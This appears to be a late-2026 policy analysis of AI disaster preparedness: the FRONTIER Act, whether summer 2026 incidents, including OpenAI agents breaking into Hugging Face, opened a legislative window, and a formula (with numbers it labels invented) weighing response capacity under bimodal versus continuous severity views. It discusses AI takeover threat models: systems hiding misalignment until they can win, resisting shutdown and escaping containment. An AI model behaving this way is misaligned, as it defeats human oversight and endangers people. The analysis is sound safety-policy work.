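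*Will there be warning shots?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, also cautions that an AI disaster might show that something was wrong without showing how to fix it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to find the cause and correct it, but AI developers understand their models far less well. The page still advises people to prepare now if they hope to make use of a warning.

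A second danger is that the law ready to pass after a disaster is a bad one. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI, and companies can draft bills in advance too. In June 2026, the most developed federal proposal was a draft called the Great American AI Act. Charlie Bullock, Winter's co-author, thought it was the best federal framework yet but would do more harm than good as written, because it would override too many state laws (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). If a disaster had struck that month, Congress might have passed it anyway.

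Hoping for a warning shot can also excuse inaction, because advocates who assume that nothing will pass until people die have little reason to lobby now. But legislators have sometimes acted without a disaster. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed the Great American AI Act before any model had done great harm. She wrote that she did so because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026.

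Elmore's objections weigh much more against waiting for a disaster than against drafting a bill. Advocates can seek a vote on the bill now, learn who opposes it, and correct its faults. If a disaster happens before it passes, they will have a better bill and people who already know it.

### The FRONTIER Act from draft to December 2026

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. Its 45 sections covered subjects from school lessons about AI to cybersecurity. One section would have given the federal testing centre CAISI $100 million a year and made it a regulator. In return, the draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington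 Examiner) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the two introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Four more sponsors joined them, for a total of three Republicans and three Democrats. Some of the bill's provisions are stronger than the draft's, including an emergency power to suspend models and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, down from 15 days. The bill also overrides fewer state laws. But the sponsors dropped the draft's whistleblower protections, which Bullock had criticised as too weak.

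The reporting rule would fill a gap in California's law. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defines a critical safety incident to include unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control, even if no one is hurt. An agent's escape from a test would probably count, though that depends on how officials interpret "loss of control".

Compared with the package above, the bill is strongest on text and sponsors. Its lead official would be a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules. If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, some of its main requirements might not have been settled until the end of June. The bill also provides no money for the office, which could slow the work further.

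The bill's provisions for expiry and review are uneven. An emergency order would expire after 45 days, or 90 once final, unless the secretary made a fresh finding of danger. The limits on state laws have no end date, although those in the June draft would have ended after three years. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the under secretary could raise but not lower the computing threshold that determines which models the bill covers. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

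Many AI policy groups praised the bill, though Trahan's office selected the comments. In the office's *What They're Saying*, Bullock called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere but expected passage to be "a pretty heavy lift". AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits, wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. That change would matter a lot if a disaster happened during those first 180 days.

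Progress then slowed. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, was pressing for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A revised text appeared in mid-November, but the bill had not become law by early December.

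### Whether the summer's incidents opened a window

The dates suggest that the FRONTIER Act was not a response to the attack on Hugging Face, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. The sponsors had been revising their draft since early June, and the text from Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), carries a time stamp from the morning of 22 July, less than a day after the admission. Congress was also working on AI legislation before the agents attacked. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill to put CAISI into law on 25 June.

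The incidents did influence later proposals. Subramanyam's containment language responded directly to them, and members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act that same week. By mid-September, Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. California's shutdown recommendations followed in November.

The most drastic federal proposal, which Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled on 23 September, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It had not become law by early December either. A permanent ban is hard to pass and would need a definition that inspectors could apply to a model before anyone finished building it. Kingdon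 observed that advocates often introduce bills that have no immediate chance of passing so that colleagues get used to an idea. The Sanders bill may matter more for getting Congress used to the idea of a ban than as a law for 2026.

Despite the attention to AI, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House did pass a bill that week on how data centres affect energy costs, perhaps because voters receive an electricity bill every month, whereas few of them had lost anything when agents broke into Hugging Face.

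Birkland's work would predict this outcome. The incidents were sudden, unusual and suggestive of greater harm to come, so they met much of the definition of a focusing event. But they killed nobody and left no large group of victims to demand a law. Congress had several proposals for addressing the problem but too little political pressure to choose one.

The summer's incidents therefore seem to have moved AI up the political agenda without creating an opportunity to pass a federal law by December. Five months is too short to call that a failure, since the education act took 11 months after Sputnik and the cyber reporting law took 15 months after SolarWinds. If a law does pass, its cause will be hard to identify, because Mythos, the export controls on Anthropic's models and the incidents all came within about four months.

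The November elections may have done more than the incidents to create a chance to pass legislation. Democrats won control of both chambers from January, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, although AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. The FRONTIER Act and the Sanders bill will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. A new version would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

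## What response capacity is worth if disasters come in all sizes, and if they do not

A bill drafted for use after a disaster is useless if the first serious AI disaster leaves nobody able to pass it. Hotlines, shutdown powers and drills might also be of little use in that case. On the bimodal severity view, AI failures are mostly minor or terminal, so few disasters would be of the size these measures are meant for. On the continuous view, governments will probably face several disasters of that size. A government that switched from the continuous view to the bimodal one should certainly spend its money differently, but whether it should spend much less depends on whether anyone could still stop a terminal catastrophe once it had begun.

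### The argument for all or nothing

In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the main argument for the bimodal view of loss of control. He thinks people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if misaligned. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle, and he expects that with unlimited retries people would work out within a century which ideas were sound.

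Weaker systems could still fail in ways that people survive, but Yudkowsky argues that people would not learn enough from those failures, because he expects many problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous. For example, an AI has no reason to try to replace its programmers until it has a realistic chance of succeeding. Another problem is that an AI may deliberately look better aligned than it is. If this starts about midway through the sequence of problems, around half of them will first appear when developers can no longer trust what they observe. Developers could try to provoke these later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them accurately and find solutions that still worked in a stronger system.

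Yudkowsky thinks a misaligned AI would show no sign of being misaligned until it was almost certain to win. Unlike an earthquake, an AI that planned ahead would have good reason to avoid any attack that did great damage but left people able to switch it off. Those attacks would make up the middle of the severity range. If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

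This last step seems the weakest. An AI could misjudge its chances, or act early because its developer was about to replace it. If many different systems were in use, the least patient might act first. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 with no apparent prospect of lasting success. But that incident is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view, because he expects weaker systems to fail in survivable ways.

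### The argument for a range of sizes

Paul Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try but rejects much of the rest of his argument. Christiano expects AI to improve gradually. By the time an AI could overpower humanity with the molecular machines Yudkowsky describes, slightly weaker AIs would already have killed people by more ordinary means or greatly advanced human research. Developers also keep training models to do impressive things, which selects against models that hide their abilities. He therefore expects people to encounter nearly dangerous systems before dangerous ones. He adds that researchers can study deception in advance and, if they solve it, study the problems it would have hidden.

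The point about training applies better to abilities than to intentions, because a model could do impressive work on every task and still wait for a good moment to disobey. Christiano himself described such systems in *What failure looks like* (2019), where AIs that seek influence start by being useful and looking as harmless as possible. Some occasionally fail badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money or a law enforcement system seizes resources to avoid being shut down. Eventually a chain of such failures grows too large for people to recover from.

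Christiano therefore expects a range of failures ending in a terminal one, much like Apollo Research's degrees of loss of control. He also says there is a good chance that the terminal event would be an abrupt "coup" with little opportunity for resistance. He and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about how much people will see and learn beforehand.

Data on other kinds of disaster support the continuous view. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) examined insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They found more than 150 cyber events that hit several organisations at once, and compared them with known events that cost $1 billion or more. They measured size by the number of victims, because claims do not show the full economic loss. Events ten times larger were five to seven times rarer.

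If an event ten times as large is only 5.5 times as rare, events of the larger size cause about 1.8 times as much expected loss as events of the smaller size (10 ÷ 5.5). Expected loss rises again with each further tenfold increase in size, until something limits how large events can get. On the continuous view, most of the expected harm could therefore come from disasters larger than any so far, even though a government would spend most of its time on smaller ones.

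The estimate is uncertain for the largest losses, where it matters most. Henderson and colleagues expect a loss of $100–250 billion about once every 206 years, but their repeated estimates of that interval had a standard deviation of 621 years. A lognormal distribution, under which huge events are much rarer, fitted the data about as well. They also point out that people's reactions can limit a disaster. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies that heard about it in time switched off their computers by hand, a small example of how response capacity can prevent extreme losses.

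AI failures may be starting to follow a similar pattern. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which is about insuring AI agents, says that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest single losses are rising. A typical case in 2022 was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, but by 2026 there were a growing number of lawsuits over deaths.

Experts also expect a wide range of outcomes. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) asked 272 experts to estimate how severe the harm from 24 AI risks would be over the next five years. The experts put substantial probability on both the middle of the scale and its top level, "catastrophic", which starts at about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, while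 Henderson and colleagues' historical rate implies only about a 2.4 per cent chance of a cyber loss of at least $100 billion in five years. The gap is partly because the experts were also considering bioweapons, but they probably also expect AI to make past rates a poor guide.

This survey is weaker evidence against the bimodal view than it appears, because its top level has no upper limit. A pandemic that killed two million people would count the same as human extinction. The cyber claims include no attacker that was waiting for a chance to take over the world. Both sources support a continuous range of sizes for accidents and misuse, but neither tests Yudkowsky's argument about an AI that waits to act until it can take over.

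### Misuse of all sizes and a sudden takeover

A person can accept both the cyber data and Yudkowsky's argument. On this mixed view, misuse causes harm of every size, because criminals and terrorists differ in skill, money and aims, and few would wait until they could defeat humanity. An AI takeover, however, either fails early or succeeds completely.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold something close to this view. Their website says that superintelligences don't give warning shots, and that any clear AI disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. One of its examples is a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon. A critical response to their book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists three questions they leave open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

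The mixed view seems to fit present evidence best. Misuse already does harm on many scales, and nobody has yet observed a takeover attempt serious enough to show whether such attempts vary in size. The mixed view also helps a government decide what to do first, because preparing for misuse can help early on, whereas the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues suggests that preparations for loss of control may achieve little until they are nearly complete.

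### A formula for the value of capacity

A simple formula can show how much the choice of view matters. Let V be the number of lives that response capacity saves on average over some planning period, such as ten years:

V = p_m·r_m·L_m + p_m·w·d·L_T + p_T·r_T·L_T − H

The letters mean:

- p_m and p_T: the probabilities of a mid-scale disaster and of a terminal catastrophe, if nobody responds to it.
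- L_m and L_T: the lives each would cost.
- r_m and r_T: the share of each loss that response avoids. For a terminal catastrophe, this is in effect the chance of stopping it.
- w: the added chance that a protective law passes after a mid-scale disaster because somebody had prepared it.
- d: the amount by which that law lowers the probability of a terminal catastrophe.
- H: the lives that the capacity itself costs, for example through mistaken shutdowns.

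The first term is disaster relief in a broad sense, including cutting off a cyberattack and treating the injured. The second is the value of prepared legislation, and the third is the value of stopping a terminal catastrophe that is already under way.

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a mid-scale disaster would kill 100,000 people (L_m = 100,000) and response would save a fifth of them (r_m = 0.2). A terminal catastrophe would kill 8 billion (L_T = 8 billion) and has a 10 per cent chance of happening (p_T = 0.1). Responders could stop one in a thousand such catastrophes (r_T = 0.001). Preparation raises the chance that the law passes by 10 percentage points (w = 0.1), and the law would lower terminal risk by one percentage point, from 10 to 9 per cent (d = 0.01). Suppose also, for now, that the capacity does no harm (H = 0).

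Someone who holds the continuous view might set p_m at 0.3. The three terms are then:

- Relief: 0.3 × 0.2 × 100,000 = 6,000 lives.
- Prepared law: 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 2.4 million lives.
- Stopping a terminal catastrophe: 0.1 × 0.001 × 8 billion = 800,000 lives.

On the bimodal view, p_m might be 0.01. On the mixed view it could be 0.3 again, but a disaster caused by misuse would probably lead to laws that mostly address misuse, so the table uses a smaller d of 0.001 for that view.

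| Lives saved on average (invented numbers) | Continuous | Mixed | Bimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | 6,000 | 6,000 | 200 |
| Prepared law | 2,400,000 | 240,000 | 80,000 |
| Stopping a terminal catastrophe | 800,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Total | 3,206,000 | 1,046,000 | 880,200 |
| Total if r_T = 0 | 2,406,000 | 246,000 | 80,200 |

Disaster relief and prepared law are worth one-thirtieth as much under the bimodal view as under the continuous view, because both depend on a mid-scale disaster happening. The value of stopping a terminal catastrophe does not change, so its share of the total rises from 25 to 91 per cent. A government that took the bimodal view should therefore move money from disaster relief and draft bills to early detection and containment. This matches the pilot's finding on which capabilities were needed only in existential scenarios.

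The bimodal total could exceed the continuous one. People who expect few mid-scale disasters often think a terminal catastrophe is quite likely. If p_T were 0.5, the third term alone would be 4 million lives, more than the whole continuous total. Saeri and colleagues mention a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3 per cent. With p_T at 0.03, the third term would be 240,000 lives.

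### If nobody can stop a terminal catastrophe

If response can't stop a terminal catastrophe, r_T is zero and the third term disappears. The continuous total then falls by a quarter, to about 2.4 million, while the bimodal total falls by 91 per cent, to 80,200. Response capacity therefore loses nearly all its value under the bimodal view only if r_T is also zero. If p_m were zero as well, the capacity would have no value, or negative value if it did any harm.

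Even then, ordinary disaster planning might pay for itself. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, the 200 lives that relief saves in the bimodal column are worth $2 billion. This could easily justify a hotline and a few dozen technicians, though perhaps not a large new agency.

Yudkowsky would presumably put r_T close to zero. Christiano also thinks humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if an extremely powerful unaligned AI were running on a server farm. Any realistic chance of stopping a takeover therefore depends on catching an AI that is only just capable of one, or catching a stronger one before it acts. This is more likely if AI improves gradually, as Christiano expects, because the first AI to try might be barely strong enough. So r_T depends more on how suddenly AI improves than on whether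 disasters come in all sizes.

Stopping one attempt would not be enough either. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. If responders had an even chance of stopping each of six attempts, they would stop all six less than 2 per cent of the time. Stix and colleagues think that once AI systems have enough ability and access to cause a loss of control, society has to keep preventing it indefinitely, because an ordinary malfunction could start one even if researchers had solved alignment. The r_T in the formula should therefore cover the whole planning period, not a single incident.

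The formula's greatest weakness may be that nobody can measure r_T as precisely as it requires. The difference between zero and one in a thousand amounts to 800,000 lives in the example, but no drill or exercise could tell the two apart, so the figure can't justify a particular budget. Research into whether people could detect and contain a hostile AI is still worth a good deal, because the answer affects the bimodal total far more than any improvement in relief could.

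Records from finance illustrate why response may fail against the very largest events. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) studied emergency powers to halt blockchain-based financial software that no bank controls. Fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80 per cent of the losses that such powers could have addressed, so fast intervention was worth most in a few enormous thefts. But those losses exclude more than $70 billion lost in collapses, such as that of the exchange FTX, that no emergency override could have prevented. A government would likewise overrate its response capacity if it assumed that response works equally well against disasters of every size.

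### The disaster has to come first and teach the right lesson

In the continuous column, three-quarters of the value comes from a law passed after a mid-scale disaster. The disaster must happen before any terminal catastrophe, with enough time left for the law to take effect. With only an even chance of that, the term would fall from 2.4 million to 1.2 million. The time could be short. Christiano thinks AI will probably take years to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition, but sees a real chance that it takes months. Agencies would need some of that time to write the rules.

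Responding to some disasters would take up the time that governments were supposed to gain from them. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, warns that a severe pandemic could overwhelm governments without slowing AI development much. Officials would then struggle to pass and enforce a difficult law when they had the most reason to do so.

The law also has to reduce terminal risk, and a disaster caused by a weak AI or by terrorists may prompt a law that doesn't. The LessWrong post finds that people might respond to several possible disasters by making society more resilient instead of restraining AI. After an AI-assisted pandemic, investigators might never establish that AI played a part, and governments would probably use AI to develop treatments. After a cyberattack, companies could argue that defenders need better models. If the resulting law sped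 up dangerous AI development and raised terminal risk by a tenth of a percentage point, d would be −0.001 and the term would be a loss of 240,000 lives.

If Anyone Builds It gives a discouraging example from biology. Experts worried before COVID-19 about research that makes viruses more dangerous, and afterwards many thought a laboratory leak might have caused the pandemic. Yet as of August 2025, such research continued almost without restriction around the world.

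The disaster that gets the most attention may not be the most informative. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, did not reach the pipeline's control systems, but it led to queues for petrol and direct White House involvement. The attackers who cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015 used more sophisticated methods, but according to the LessWrong post, the attacks on Ukraine's grid left little lasting impression outside the security community.

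A law drafted before a disaster can partly avoid this problem, because its drafters do not have to limit it to the danger the disaster reveals. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the attacks of September 2001 to do so, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. It suggests that politicians might similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. That seems possible, but opponents would find it easier to attack a law so loosely connected to its justification.

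### A success that makes people careless

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano warns that if people do well at stopping small AI failures early, they "may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". Responding well to small failures could therefore remove the evidence that would have persuaded governments to do more, and could also convince them that they already have AI under control.

Suppose governments handle a mid-scale disaster well, become overconfident and put off stricter rules. If this raises the chance of a terminal catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss under the same invented numbers is 0.3 × 0.001 × 8 billion, or 2.4 million lives. That would cancel the entire benefit of the prepared law, even though the increase in risk would be too small for anyone to observe.

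Responding badly on purpose would be a terrible remedy, because it would let people die for a lesson that legislators might ignore or misunderstand, as Elmore expects them to. Governments can instead make sure that a contained incident still leaves evidence. American aviation officials investigate every crash exhaustively, and If Anyone Builds It credits their detailed understanding with keeping fatal accidents below one in 20 million flight hours. The AI incidents of summer 2026 killed nobody but still drew a political response, largely because those involved published what had happened. A government that contains an AI incident should therefore have someone outside the response team write a public account of how close it came to failing.

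Developers face a similar difficulty when they correct a model. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic described an approach called "bumpers", in which they look for signs of misalignment, try to fix the cause and repeat until the system appears well aligned. They bet that this will usually take fairly few attempts. If the same problems keep returning, they would change plans and explain why alignment looks so hard. Monitoring after release gives them more chances to catch mistakes.

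This plan depends on being able to try more than once, so it conflicts directly with Yudkowsky's claim that alignment must work on the first critical try. The plan is sensible if a dangerous flaw keeps producing visible signs. But if training only teaches a model to hide those signs, the model will look safe while keeping the flaw, and everyone will trust it more than before.

### Relief that prevents a larger catastrophe, and harm from response

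The formula leaves out the possibility that relief might prevent an unrecoverable failure. Christiano expects such a failure to begin when society is already vulnerable, for example during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Automated systems would fail under the strain, and each failure would make the next more likely. Restoring power and payments quickly might stop this chain of failures while recovery was still possible.

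Suppose one mid-scale disaster in a thousand would grow into a terminal catastrophe, and good response would prevent a fifth of these. In the continuous column, this would save another 480,000 lives on average (0.3 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 8 billion), 80 times the value of relief alone. In the bimodal column, it would save 16,000. Responding well to an ordinary earthquake could bring the same benefit, which is a reason to keep general emergency services strong even if mid-scale AI disasters turn out to be rare.

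H is also unlikely to be zero. If there were a one-in-ten chance that officials would mistakenly shut down hospital software and cause 500 deaths, H would be 50 expected deaths. That is tiny compared with the value of a prepared law, but it is a quarter of the value of relief in the bimodal column. Sweeping emergency powers kept for disasters that never came could do much more harm if a government used them to silence opponents or stay in office. On the bimodal view, a narrow power to cut off particular machines is therefore easier to justify than broad powers over a whole industry.

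### Money that could go to prevention

Money spent on response can't also go to prevention, which reduces p_T, the chance of a terminal catastrophe. In the example, a response programme that saves 3.2 million lives on average is worth as much as lowering p_T from 10 per cent to 9.96 per cent. On the bimodal view, the same programme is worth only as much as lowering it to 9.989 per cent. If better alignment research or stricter testing before release would lower p_T by more than this for the same money, the government should spend it there.

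Experts seem to think prevention could achieve far more. Saeri and colleagues asked them to imagine that governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. With those efforts, the estimated five-year chance of a catastrophic outcome from dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent, and the chance from AI misalignment fell by about eight percentage points, to 9 per cent. Eight points is about 200 times the break-even figure of 0.04 points. However, the efforts were unspecified and worldwide, so they might cost far more than one country's response budget, and they could have included some response measures.

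Saeri and colleagues also favour acting early, through the companies that develop general-purpose models and the governments that regulate them. They argue that for the most dangerous risks, measures by users or by companies that build products on a model would come too late or be too small in scale. This argument applies less to a government that can order a data centre to cut off a customer, though such an order could still come too late.

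Response is most useful as a backstop when it does not share the weaknesses of prevention. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) similarly argues that combining alignment techniques helps only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances. Cutting the power to a building works regardless of the goals of the model running there, so it could succeed where training had failed, provided that the responders' own tools do not depend on the same model.

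Many purchases help with both prevention and response. A record of who rents large clusters of AI chips helps regulators find dangerous training runs and helps responders find an escaped model. Secure storage for model weights prevents theft and gives investigators fewer copies to look for. Governments should probably buy these first, along with very cheap response measures such as a hotline and a list of night-time contacts. After that, someone who holds the bimodal view and thinks r_T is near zero should put nearly everything into prevention. On the continuous view, there is a good case for continuing to invest in both prevention and response.

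### What would favour each view

The sizes of future AI disasters are the most obvious evidence. If the number of incidents falls steadily as the death toll rises from tens to hundreds to thousands, the continuous view will look more plausible, at least for accidents and misuse. The record has to separate these from loss of control, because ten large cyberattacks by criminals would fit the mixed view as well as the continuous one and would provide little evidence about what a misaligned AI might do.

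The best evidence for a continuous range of loss-of-control disasters would be an AI that acted against its operators, did great damage and was then stopped. The evidence would be especially strong if the AI had understood that it would probably fail, since Yudkowsky's argument assumes that a capable AI waits until it is likely to succeed. Christiano's position would also gain support if fixes that researchers developed on weak models kept working on much stronger ones without new kinds of failure.

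The bimodal view would gain support if models became more capable and visibly misbehaved less, but tamper-proof logs or tools that examine a model's internal workings then showed that some models had been concealing their intentions. Sudden jumps in ability would also support it, as would serious problems that appeared only in the strongest models after every weaker one had passed the same tests.

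A long period without any mid-scale disaster would be weak evidence about future risk, because it could mean that AI is safe, that prevention works, or that dangerous systems are waiting to act. A government that sees losses of every size might also wrongly conclude that nothing sudden could happen. According to Perrier, random fluctuations near a threshold can make an AI system jump abruptly from one state to another, and the damage from such jumps can still follow a heavy-tailed distribution.

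Governments can also gather evidence about r_T before a disaster. Researchers could have a strong model try to hide in a sealed network, and ask a response team to find and remove every copy. If teams kept succeeding as models improved, containment would deserve more money even under the bimodal view. If teams began to fail against models that developers were about to release, the money would do more good preventing escapes.
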